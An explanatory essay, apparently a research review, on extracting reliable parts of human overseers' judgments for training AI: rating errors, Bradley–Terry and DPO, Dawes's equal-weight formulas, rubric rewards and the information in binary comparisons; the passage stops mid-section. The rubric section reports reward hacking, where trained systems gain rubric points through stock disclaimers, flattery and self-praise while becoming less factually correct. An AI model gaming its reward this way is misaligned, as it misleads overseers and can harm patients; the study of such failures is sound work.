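# Extracting Only the Reliable Component of a Human Overseer's Judgment

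## The parts of a human judgment and the ways each can be wrong

Developers use the judgments of people, called overseers, to train AI systems, to test them and to stop them when something goes wrong. A judgment usually carries several pieces of information, and people give some of them more reliably than others. For example, someone may be sure that one answer is better than another but have no firm idea by how much. Some training methods therefore learn from only one piece, such as a ranking, an approval or a decision to step in. The piece that a method learns from or acts on is its kept component. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgments matter at every stage of training and that researchers have studied the psychology behind them remarkably little.

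Suppose a patient asks an AI system whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and a physician reviews two answers. The physician scores the first answer 7 out of 10 and the second 5, and prefers the first. The second contains the sentence "Ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure medicines." The physician marks this sentence as false and writes instead that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these medicines. The physician also gives a reason, which is that a patient who believed the original sentence might take the drug for weeks.

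| Part | In the physician's review | What a learner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | First answer acceptable, second not (if the pass mark is 6) | Make the first kind of answer more likely and the second less |
| Order | First above second | Rank answers |
| Strength | Two points apart | Give large differences more weight than small ones |
| Location | One sentence | Blame that sentence and spare the rest |
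| Timing | The moment of the objection | Treat what was about to happen as bad |
| Correction | The rewritten sentence | Imitate it, or rank the corrected answer above the original |
| Reasons | The danger to the patient | Apply the lesson to other drugs |

Feedback that only ranks options is ordinal. Scores are cardinal feedback if the differences between them are meaningful, so that the step from 5 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 9.

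The timing of the physician's feedback matters little in a written review, but it would matter if the physician watched the answer appear word by word and pressed a stop button. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains what a learner can infer from such a signal by treating every signal as a choice among options. A person who switches a robot off has chosen "what the robot did so far, then nothing" over "what the robot was about to do", and the learner can record this as an ordinary comparison. A correction works the same way, since the person preferred the corrected version to the original. The inference can go wrong because the learner has to guess what the options were. If it assumes the physician would have marked every false sentence, it will treat an unmarked sentence as approved, when the physician may only have skimmed it.

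Marking where an error occurs gives information that an overall score lacks. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3*, a low mark for factual accuracy does not show where the mistake is, and an answer can run to thousands of words. Written reasons should carry even more information, but models do not always learn better from them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain in writing why they preferred one answer to another. A model trained to write such an explanation before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how often a model picks the better of two answers. A model trained to name the winner without an explanation scored 90.0. There were fewer than 7,000 training pairs, so this may show only that free text is hard to learn from in small amounts.

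### Three kinds of error

Random error varies from one judgment to the next and averages out over many. It makes every judgment of strength less reliable, but it affects order mainly when two answers are close. Suppose each of the physician's scores varies independently from day to day, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one point. The two-point gap would then measure between 0.6 and 3.4 on about two days in three, so a single review is a poor measure of strength. The order would flip on only about 8% of days, compared with about 36% if the answers were really half a point apart.

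Physicians' actual disagreements look much like this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to medical questions met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and divided over borderline ones. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because the study used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement. The pattern was weaker but still present in a check designed to reduce this overlap.

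Miscalibration is a rater's own way of using a scale. Suppose two colleagues agree with the physician about everything medical, but one is lenient and scores the answers 9 and 8, while the other is severe and scores them 4 and 1. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, model each rater as converting an answer's true value into a score through a function that is unknown, except that better answers get higher scores. Any such function preserves the rater's order but can change the gaps between scores by any amount. Here the gap is 2 points for the physician, 1 for the lenient colleague and 3 for the severe one. Miscalibration can also distort direction if direction comes from a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, the lenient colleague passes both answers and the severe one fails both.

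The problem is worse when different people score different answers. If the severe colleague sees only the first answer and the lenient one only the second, the scores are 4 and 8, and the worse answer wins. Wang and Shah proved that scores can still be useful beyond the ranking they imply. Here there is no ranking to use, because nobody has compared the two answers. But if raters are assigned to answers at random, a rule that usually picks the higher-scored answer, and does so more often when the gap is wide, will pick the better answer more often than a coin toss would, whatever the raters' private scales.

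How much miscalibration matters depends on the question. In the HealthBench data, which physician was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. These were yes-or-no verdicts, which leave little room for personal scales, so the figure does not carry over to scores out of ten. A further 81.8% of the variation must include real differences in answer quality, because the statistical model has no separate term for quality. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore go too far in attributing it all to physicians' reactions to particular cases and variation within each physician. The idea of case-specific reactions is still useful. A physician who worries about drug interactions more than most will judge the ibuprofen answer harshly every time. Averaging over many physicians removes that quirk, which would persist if the same physician judged the answer again.

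Systematic error leans the same way each time and does not average out. If physicians in general favour long, confident answers, and the first answer is longer, then the scores, the gap and possibly the order all lean towards it, and a strong enough lean reverses the verdict. A hundred more physicians would only make the wrong result look more certain. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists some known distortions of this kind: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, and people's estimates move towards a number they saw earlier.

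Consistent leanings in people's judgments are easier to notice than to explain. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people may favour whatever they read last. The preference would be an error only if it came from the reading order.

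Marks and corrections can also be biased. A physician who relies on outdated guidance will flag true sentences as false and replace them with false ones. In the HelpSteer3 project, editors who were supposed to follow other people's written feedback often followed their own opinions at first. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect the editors cut text because deleting it is less work than writing it.

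### Discarding part of an answer, or asking a smaller question

A developer who wants only the order of two answers can collect the physician's whole review, note that the first answer scored 7 and the second scored 5, and discard the scores. Or the developer can ask the physician only which answer is better. Both methods record which answer ranked higher, but the two records may differ in content.

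Large projects often discard some of the judgments they collect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons between pairs of outputs. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-grade scale, from one output being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three grades that agreed most, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average. Pairs that averaged zero stayed in the published data but were not used to train reward models, which give outputs a numerical score. An almost identical procedure in the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference project raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement, so the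 higher figure describes the filtered data rather than the annotators.

Discarding part of a judgment after collecting it can be undone if someone keeps the originals, but it saves the overseer no effort, and any errors in the scores carry over to the order. Asking a smaller question is quicker, but it changes what the overseer does. Wang and Shah point out that in quick paid tasks people find ranking easier than scoring, and that their scores may not match their rankings; people who give two answers the same score often still prefer one of them. A physician who has to name only the better answer may also decide from the opening lines and never reach the false sentence about ibuprofen. Because the overseer does a different task in each design, an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

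### How a judgment changes a system

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to do or say in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the policy gives each possible reply a probability. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer and assign the reward. No program can check whether a story is engaging, an example from Wang and colleagues, so developers still need human feedback for tasks like that.

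Training from human feedback usually takes two steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores how good any output is. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce outputs that score highly. The overseer sees only a small share of the policy's outputs, and the reward model replaces the overseer's judgment on the rest.

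To turn comparisons into numbers, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their values, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model gives the two ibuprofen answers 1.5 and 0.5. These values are on the model's own scale and do not come from the physician's 7 and 5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a physician prefers the first answer. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal values would give 50%. Adding ten to both values leaves the probability unchanged. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the physician picks the first answer and 1.31 if the physician picks the second. Training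 adjusts the values to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's limits, including that it does not allow for ties and that it combines every quality of an answer, such as safety and helpfulness, into one number.

The formula also lets developers infer the strength of a preference from how many people share it. If 73 of 100 physicians prefer the first answer, the difference in value must be about 1; if 88 do, it must be about 2. This works because people make more random errors when two answers are close in value. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that comparisons with this kind of error reveal more about values than error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order. Their proof assumes unlimited data and errors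 that follow the formula exactly, and real projects are far from meeting those conditions. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, developers typically compare each answer only once, so the reward model has to estimate an answer's value from its resemblance to other answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the separate reward model. Its attraction is that reward models are hard to train well, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poor one can badly affect the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Ordinary training from human feedback rewards good answers and penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. For any given reward, the ideal policy under that arrangement has a known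 formula, and turning the formula around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(answer) = β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the question

Here β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Both ibuprofen answers respond to the same question, so the last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one value from the other. The remaining terms measure how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and developers can train the policy on that directly. DPO therefore keeps the same component of the judgment as ordinary training on comparisons, namely which answer won.

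Whether the missing parts matter depends on what the system has to decide. Many sets of values can fit the same feedback, which Skalse and colleagues observe is harmless as long as they all lead to the same outcome. If the task is to show the patient the better of two answers, the system only needs to know their order. Sun and colleagues make the same point about picking the best of many candidates, since rescaling the values doesn't change which candidate is best if it preserves their order.

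When outcomes are uncertain, knowing their order may not be enough to choose between actions. Suppose the system can give a middling answer for certain, or attempt an ambitious one that turns out excellent half the time and dangerous half the time. Everyone agrees that excellent is better than middling and middling is better than dangerous. If the values of these outcomes are 9, 6 and 1, the ambitious attempt averages 5, so the middling answer is the better choice. If they are 9, 4 and 1, the attempt still averages 5 but is now the better choice, even though the order is the same. A ranking, an approval, a veto or a decision to step in can be tested the same way, by checking whether the component kept from it determines the choice the system has to make.

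## Keeping which factors matter and discarding the overall verdict

Unlike a ranking, which keeps the overseer's verdict and discards the reasons for it, a design can keep the factors an overseer looks at and discard the verdict. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave an early, explicit account of this idea in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Experts choose the factors that matter, decide whether more of each is good or bad, and score each case on each factor. A formula then adds up the scores, often with equal weights, and the total replaces the experts' overall judgment. Dawes's reason was that people, especially experts, are better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. Coding means turning information into a value on a scale, as a doctor does when grading a tissue sample from 1 to 5.

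### Formulas against experts

Dawes's main example was graduate admissions. In 1969, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology students who had entered a few years earlier, from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three facts known at admission: the student's score on the GRE (an entrance test), undergraduate grades, and how selective the student's college was. He measured success by correlation, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19 with the later faculty ratings. Regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases, reached .38 on students outside the group used to fit the weights, while weighting the three facts equally reached .48.

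The low correlation of .19 for the committee's ratings is uncertain. The rating scale changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. With so few students, the result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .56. The study also covers only students the committee admitted, which removes the low end of its ratings and probably lowers the correlation.

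Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease separates coding from combining more clearly. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They coded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. The coded features did predict survival once a regression combined them, so the codings contained information that the overall ratings lost. But the regression took its weights from the survival data, so the study does not show that equal weights would have recovered that information.

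Dawes describes two applicants who can illustrate how equal weights work. The first has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, but the first applicant wins only because GRE scores are larger numbers. The formula must first standardize each factor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose applicants average 650 on the GRE with a standard deviation of 100, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25.

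| | GRE, standardized | Grades, standardized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second applicant | +0.3 | +0.8 | 1.1 |

The second applicant now wins. The choice would change only if the GRE counted more than about 2.3 times as much as grades, so committee members could disagree a lot about the weights and still pick the same person.

### Replacing judges with formulas that imitate them

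A researcher can also infer the weights from an expert's judgments, by collecting many of them and finding the weighted sum of factors that best reproduces them. The researcher then uses that sum in the expert's place. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and surprisingly, the weighted sum often predicts better than the expert. Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and found that weighted sums inferred from their judgments were more accurate than 26 of them.

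Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the formulas 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own formulas. But this result depended on how the financial ratios were scaled. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the data, 72% of the formulas beat their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, did better than both the officers and the formulas, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

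Bootstrapping works by removing random error. In Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of 259 judgment tasks, a judge's accuracy is roughly the product of three quantities:

accuracy ≈ match × predictability × consistency

Match, which is how closely the judge's weights agree with the right ones, averaged .81. Predictability, which is how well the best weighted sum could do, averaged .79. Consistency, which is how steadily the judge applies the weights, averaged .80. The product of the three is .51. A formula is perfectly consistent, so its consistency is 1 and the product rises to .64. The judges' actual average accuracy was .55, a little above .51, partly because people also use information that a weighted sum misses.

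A formula copied from a judge also copies the judge's systematic errors. If an admissions officer always gives too much weight to grades, the formula will too. To find out how much the judges' weights contributed, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 randomly weighted formulas for each task, fixing only whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the average correlations with the true outcome in four of their tasks. The last column shows the results for regression tested on new cases.

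| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, so in these tasks almost all of the judges' useful knowledge was about which factors to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

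Later evidence supports bootstrapping but shows a smaller benefit for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. Formulas beat the judges they imitated in 42 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of .07. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, which is compatible with no gain. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall gain to .23, but that estimate comes from a smaller set of studies. The gain for Einhorn's pathologists was −.01, which fits the explanation above, since greater consistency cannot correct wrong weights.

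Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found that bootstrapping helps less when judges have more expertise and when they must work out the factors themselves rather than receive them as numbers. Both meta-analyses compare judges with formulas derived from their own judgments, so neither directly tests Dawes's stronger claim about equal weights.

### When equal weights are good enough

Equal weights often work because moderate mistakes in weighting barely change the total. Suppose the factors are standardized and unrelated to one another, and their correct weights are w₁ to wₙ. The correlation between the equal-weight total and the correct total is then:

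(w₁ + … + wₙ) / √(n × (w₁² + … + wₙ²))

If three factors deserve weights of 3, 2 and 1, a score that weights them equally still has a correlation of .93 with the correctly weighted score. Getting a direction wrong does far more damage. If three factors deserve equal weight and the formula counts one of them backwards, the correlation falls to .33. The choice of weights matters even less when the factors tend to rise and fall together. *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about Dawes's paper, adds that experts tend to choose factors that are related and similarly important, which suits equal weights.

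One objection in the comments on that post is that anyone with a computer can now fit proper weights, which is a good reason to do so when there is enough data. Dawes's rule of thumb was at least 15 to 20 past cases per factor. The neurosis task had 861 patients and 11 test scores, and regression easily beat equal weights. The two grades tasks had 90 students and 10 factors, and equal weights did slightly better. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, gives an extreme example from finance, in which researchers estimated that "optimal" weights for 50 assets would need five centuries of data to beat equal shares reliably.

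Equal weighting also depends on two conditions that more data cannot supply. The first is that each factor must affect the quality of an answer in the same direction, whatever the values of the other factors. Confident wording fails this condition in answers to medical questions, because it makes a correct answer more useful but a false one more dangerous. A formula that always adds points for confidence will therefore reward false answers for sounding confident.

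The second condition is that no single factor may outweigh all the rest. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give a simple example of what happens when one does. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With one point each for correctness, the heading and the closing, the wrong answer wins by two points to one. In the formula above, if only one of ten unrelated factors matters, the equal-weight total has a correlation of .32 with the right answer. People also do worse in such cases. The judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's data averaged .51 when important factors dominated the lesser ones, compared with .66 when all factors deserved equal weight.

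Dawes also recommended equal weights where nobody can measure the right outcome. In the 1970s, Denver was arguing over which bullets its police should carry. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the policymakers named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each goal. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that beat the existing one on all three goals. The city adopted it. All but eight bullets were worse than some alternative on every goal that mattered, so even a poor choice of weights would have led to one of those eight.

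### Rubrics as rewards

AI developers also lack a measurable outcome when they train systems to give medical advice or write essays. Many now use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where software cannot check the answer. A person or an AI model writes the criteria, an AI model checks whether an answer meets each one, and a formula combines the results into a reward. When people write the criteria, this method keeps their view of what matters.

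Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", mistakes the answer should avoid, 0.9. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might have one of each: the answer should explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (essential), advise asking a pharmacist (important), suggest another painkiller (optional), and avoid claiming that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure medicines (pitfall). A short answer that meets only the essential and pitfall criteria scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or .66. A longer answer that meets every other criterion but makes the dangerous false claim scores higher, at 2.0 out of 2.9, or .69, even though the pitfall has the second-highest weight.

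Rubrics improved training in these experiments. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians, a system trained on an AI judge's plain score out of ten reached 23.9%. When the judge saw a rubric before scoring, the trained system reached 34.8% with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics an AI model wrote from reference answers. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels made little difference (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Both results fit Dawes's view that the choice of factors matters more than their weights.

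The best method overall fits Dawes less well, because it did not use the formula. The AI judge read the rubric and then gave one overall score, so the method still relied on an overall verdict, but from a model instead of a person. The gains also need an independent check, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation.

Checklists of yes-or-no items have also helped language models follow instructions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports relative gains of 5.4%, 6.9% and 6.4% on three benchmarks, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results.

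Judges who disagree overall can still agree on most separate qualities, which fits Dawes's distinction between coding and combining. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 AI judges to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons, counting only those where each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders. Seven human raters also agreed more often on separate qualities (92.8%) than overall (57.6%) when they compared 21 pairs that the researchers chose because AI judges disagreed about them.

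The high averages include weaker agreement on qualities that matter a great deal. AI judges that picked different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Still, when Cao and colleagues learned new weights from reference verdicts and left the separate comparisons unchanged, average agreement with those verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For all four models they tried, this worked better than retraining the judge when they had 256 labelled examples per dataset. With the full data, retraining did better for three of the four.

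Judgments made separately are not necessarily independent. Human raters show a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every mark, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has AI judges check one criterion at a time. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights also give an uncertain check as much influence as a confident one.

### What happens when a system trains on the rubric

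Yang and colleagues compared equal weights with weights based on importance. They had an AI model compare criteria two at a time and pick the more important one, without estimating by how much, then used a formula to convert these choices into weights. The weights apply only within a question and don't measure how much one question matters relative to another. On six benchmarks, scoring with these weights identified the better of two answers 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. The researchers chose two settings separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

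The difference was larger after training. One small AI model won 16.7% of length-adjusted comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the new weights. This is probably because training changes the answers. Dawes's applicants could not change their grades to suit the formula, but reinforcement learning pushes a system towards whatever raises the score. Two formulas that give ordinary answers similar scores can score very differently the answers produced to satisfy one of them.

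Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training a system against a list of criteria goes wrong. Some failures came from the AI model that checked whether answers met the criteria. When GPT-4o-mini checked answers to medical questions, a panel of three stronger AI models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it marked as newly satisfied early in training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one.

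A stronger checker did not solve the problem, because the rubric left things out. The same panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the stronger checker. The panel preferred the trained system on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained system on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained system's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

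Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench's human-written criteria also put most of their weight, 76%, on content that should be present. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a system can satisfy by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer. Flattery and self-praise are other known results of training on rubrics, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

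The link between these criteria and worse answers is so far only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their explanation by retraining the system with more criteria for errors. The decline in quality appeared in overall verdicts, which a rubric formula discards. Those verdicts came from AI models, so physicians' overall verdicts on the same answers would be stronger evidence of whether the system had become worse.

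## How much information one sign or comparison carries

A developer who holds a physician's scores for two answers can work out which answer scored higher, but someone who holds only the order can't work back to the scores. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, makes this general: no calculation on data can add information about what the data measure. Let X be the true quality of the answers, Y the physician's scores, and Z the result of any calculation on Y alone, such as the order. Then

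I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here the mutual information I(X; Y) is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The two sides are equal only if Z keeps all the information Y contains about X. So if a learner already has a judgment and makes the best possible use of all of it, discarding part of it never helps.

Real learners often fall short of that. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) predicted people's opinions of films they had not rated. Their method, given only a positive or negative mark for each rating, did significantly better than a standard method given the original ratings from 1 to 5. The marks contained no extra information, so the standard method must have used the ratings badly. One likely reason is that such methods treat ratings as points on an unlimited scale, even though a viewer who gives a film 5 might have given it 7 if the form allowed.

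The theorem also does not apply when a developer starts by asking a smaller question, such as which of two items is better, because the answer is not calculated from scores. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) found that paid workers' direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons the researchers derived from the workers' scores.

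### What a sign keeps

To measure the loss, suppose the first answer is truly better than the second by d, and each judgment of the gap equals d plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the judgment is positive if the first answer wins and negative if it loses. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this model in 1927. It closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a curve with slightly heavier tails. For the two ibuprofen answers, the gap is two points and its error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so d is 2/1.4, or about 1.4.

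Fisher information measures how precisely data can be used to estimate an unknown number. The best estimate of d from a large number N of judgments has a variance (squared standard deviation) of 1/(N × I), where I is the Fisher information in one judgment. The average of N full judgments has a variance of 1/N, so each full judgment has a Fisher information of 1.

For signs, the calculation starts from Φ(d), the chance that the first answer wins, which is the area under the bell curve to the left of d. Among N signs, the share of wins varies around Φ(d) with a variance of Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))/N. The learner then finds the value of d that would produce the observed share. If φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d, a small change in d changes the chance of winning by φ(d) times as much. An error in the share therefore becomes an error in d that is 1/φ(d) times as large, and the variance of the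 estimate is Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)) / (N × φ(d)²). The Fisher information in one sign is

φ(d)² / [Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))]

Since a full judgment carries 1, this is also the fraction that the sign keeps.

| True gap d | Chance that the first answer wins | Information kept | Signs that replace one full judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

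For the ibuprofen answers, the sign keeps about 30%, so it takes between three and four signs to replace one pair of scores.

When the options are close, a sign keeps most of the information in a full judgment. If one answer is better by only 0.1, finding out which one with a 5% risk of error takes about 270 full judgments or 425 signs. At d = 0, the sign keeps exactly 2/π of the information. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) proved that no method that records one bit per judgment can do better in the long run under this kind of noise, even if each question depends on the answers so far.

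The figures at the bottom of the table are low because signs give little information about the size of a large gap. Its direction is easy to learn, since a single sign identifies the better answer 99.9% of the time when d is 3. But nearly every sign would also be positive if d were 4 or 10.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This too is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the result becomes certain. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to choose which pairs of outputs annotators should compare. It favours pairs that differ in varied ways and whose result is not nearly certain.

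### Recovering size from disagreement

A learner can infer the size of a gap only from how often signs disagree, and when they rarely disagree, a few signs can change the estimate substantially. Suppose 100 independent signs compare two answers whose true gap is 2. On average, about 98 favour the better answer, and a result of exactly 98 gives an estimate of 2.05. With 96 the estimate is 1.75, and with 99 it is 2.33. About one time in ten all 100 signs agree, and then the estimate has no upper limit, because a larger gap always fits unanimous signs better. If the true gap is 3, all 100 agree 87% of the time. Shah and colleagues proved that, for this reason, the worst-case error in estimating values from comparisons is infinite without a known limit on how far apart items can be, so they had to assume one.

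Skalse and colleagues proved that random error can reveal size, and Davenport and colleagues found a counterpart in tables of film ratings. Very different tables can produce the same positive and negative marks when there is no noise, but with the right amount of noise, one can sometimes recover the table from the marks about as accurately as from full ratings.

A more careful overseer can therefore make the size of a gap harder to recover. With a true gap of 2, a sign carries the most information about size when the error has a standard deviation of about 1.3, and even then it carries only 15% of the information in a full judgment whose error has a standard deviation of 1. As the standard deviation falls below 1.3, the signs agree more often, which makes the order more certain but leaves less disagreement from which to estimate the gap.

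The formula also requires the disagreement to come from random error with a known distribution. If 999 of 1,000 signs favour the first answer, the gap is 3.1 for errors that follow a bell curve, 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry curve, and 4.4 for the heavier-tailed Laplace curve described below, each with a standard deviation of 1. Real judgments can depart much further from the model. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost everyone will prefer the clean one, and the formula will give a huge gap for a trivial improvement.

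The amount of error can also differ from pair to pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference between two answers by the attention that people give to it:

log odds of preferring A = default tendency + attention × true difference

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The default tendency covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. A 50–50 split can mean that two answers are about equally good or that one contains a serious mistake few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap. This complicates the advice to collect comparisons on evenly split pairs, because some of those pairs may be the ones annotators are least able to judge. In Xing's model, halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed to identify the better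 answer.

Varying attention can even make the estimated ranking wrong. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and people attend most closely to the difference between B and C. About 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority is right about every pair. But if people compare each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Collecting more votes would not change this. No method could recover the gaps between the values from the votes alone, because if attention can differ freely between pairs, any values that agree with the majorities fit the votes equally well.

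The problem is detectable because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log odds for A over C. In the example they add up to 2.4, but the actual log odds for A over C are 0.4. Xing found such mismatches, larger than chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Varying attention would explain them, but so would voters with different tastes or different kinds of question, so the cause cannot be determined from the votes.

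A learner can also find out about size by changing the question. Kipnis and Duchi show that a learner can use a small first batch of signs to estimate the gap roughly, then ask whether each later judgment falls above or below that estimate. This brings the information kept back up to 64%, whatever the true gap. The physician's second question might be "Is the first answer better by at least two points?" This is still a yes-or-no question, but it works only if "two points" has a stable meaning for the physician, so it brings back the risk of miscalibration that signs were supposed to avoid. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) measures how long people take to choose, which adds information mainly when preferences are strong and signs carry the least.

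### When signs beat average scores

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, for which averaging is the best way to combine full scores. Averaging works less well when large errors are more common, for example because some raters misread the scale and enter 1 when they mean 10. A standard model of such errors is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve.

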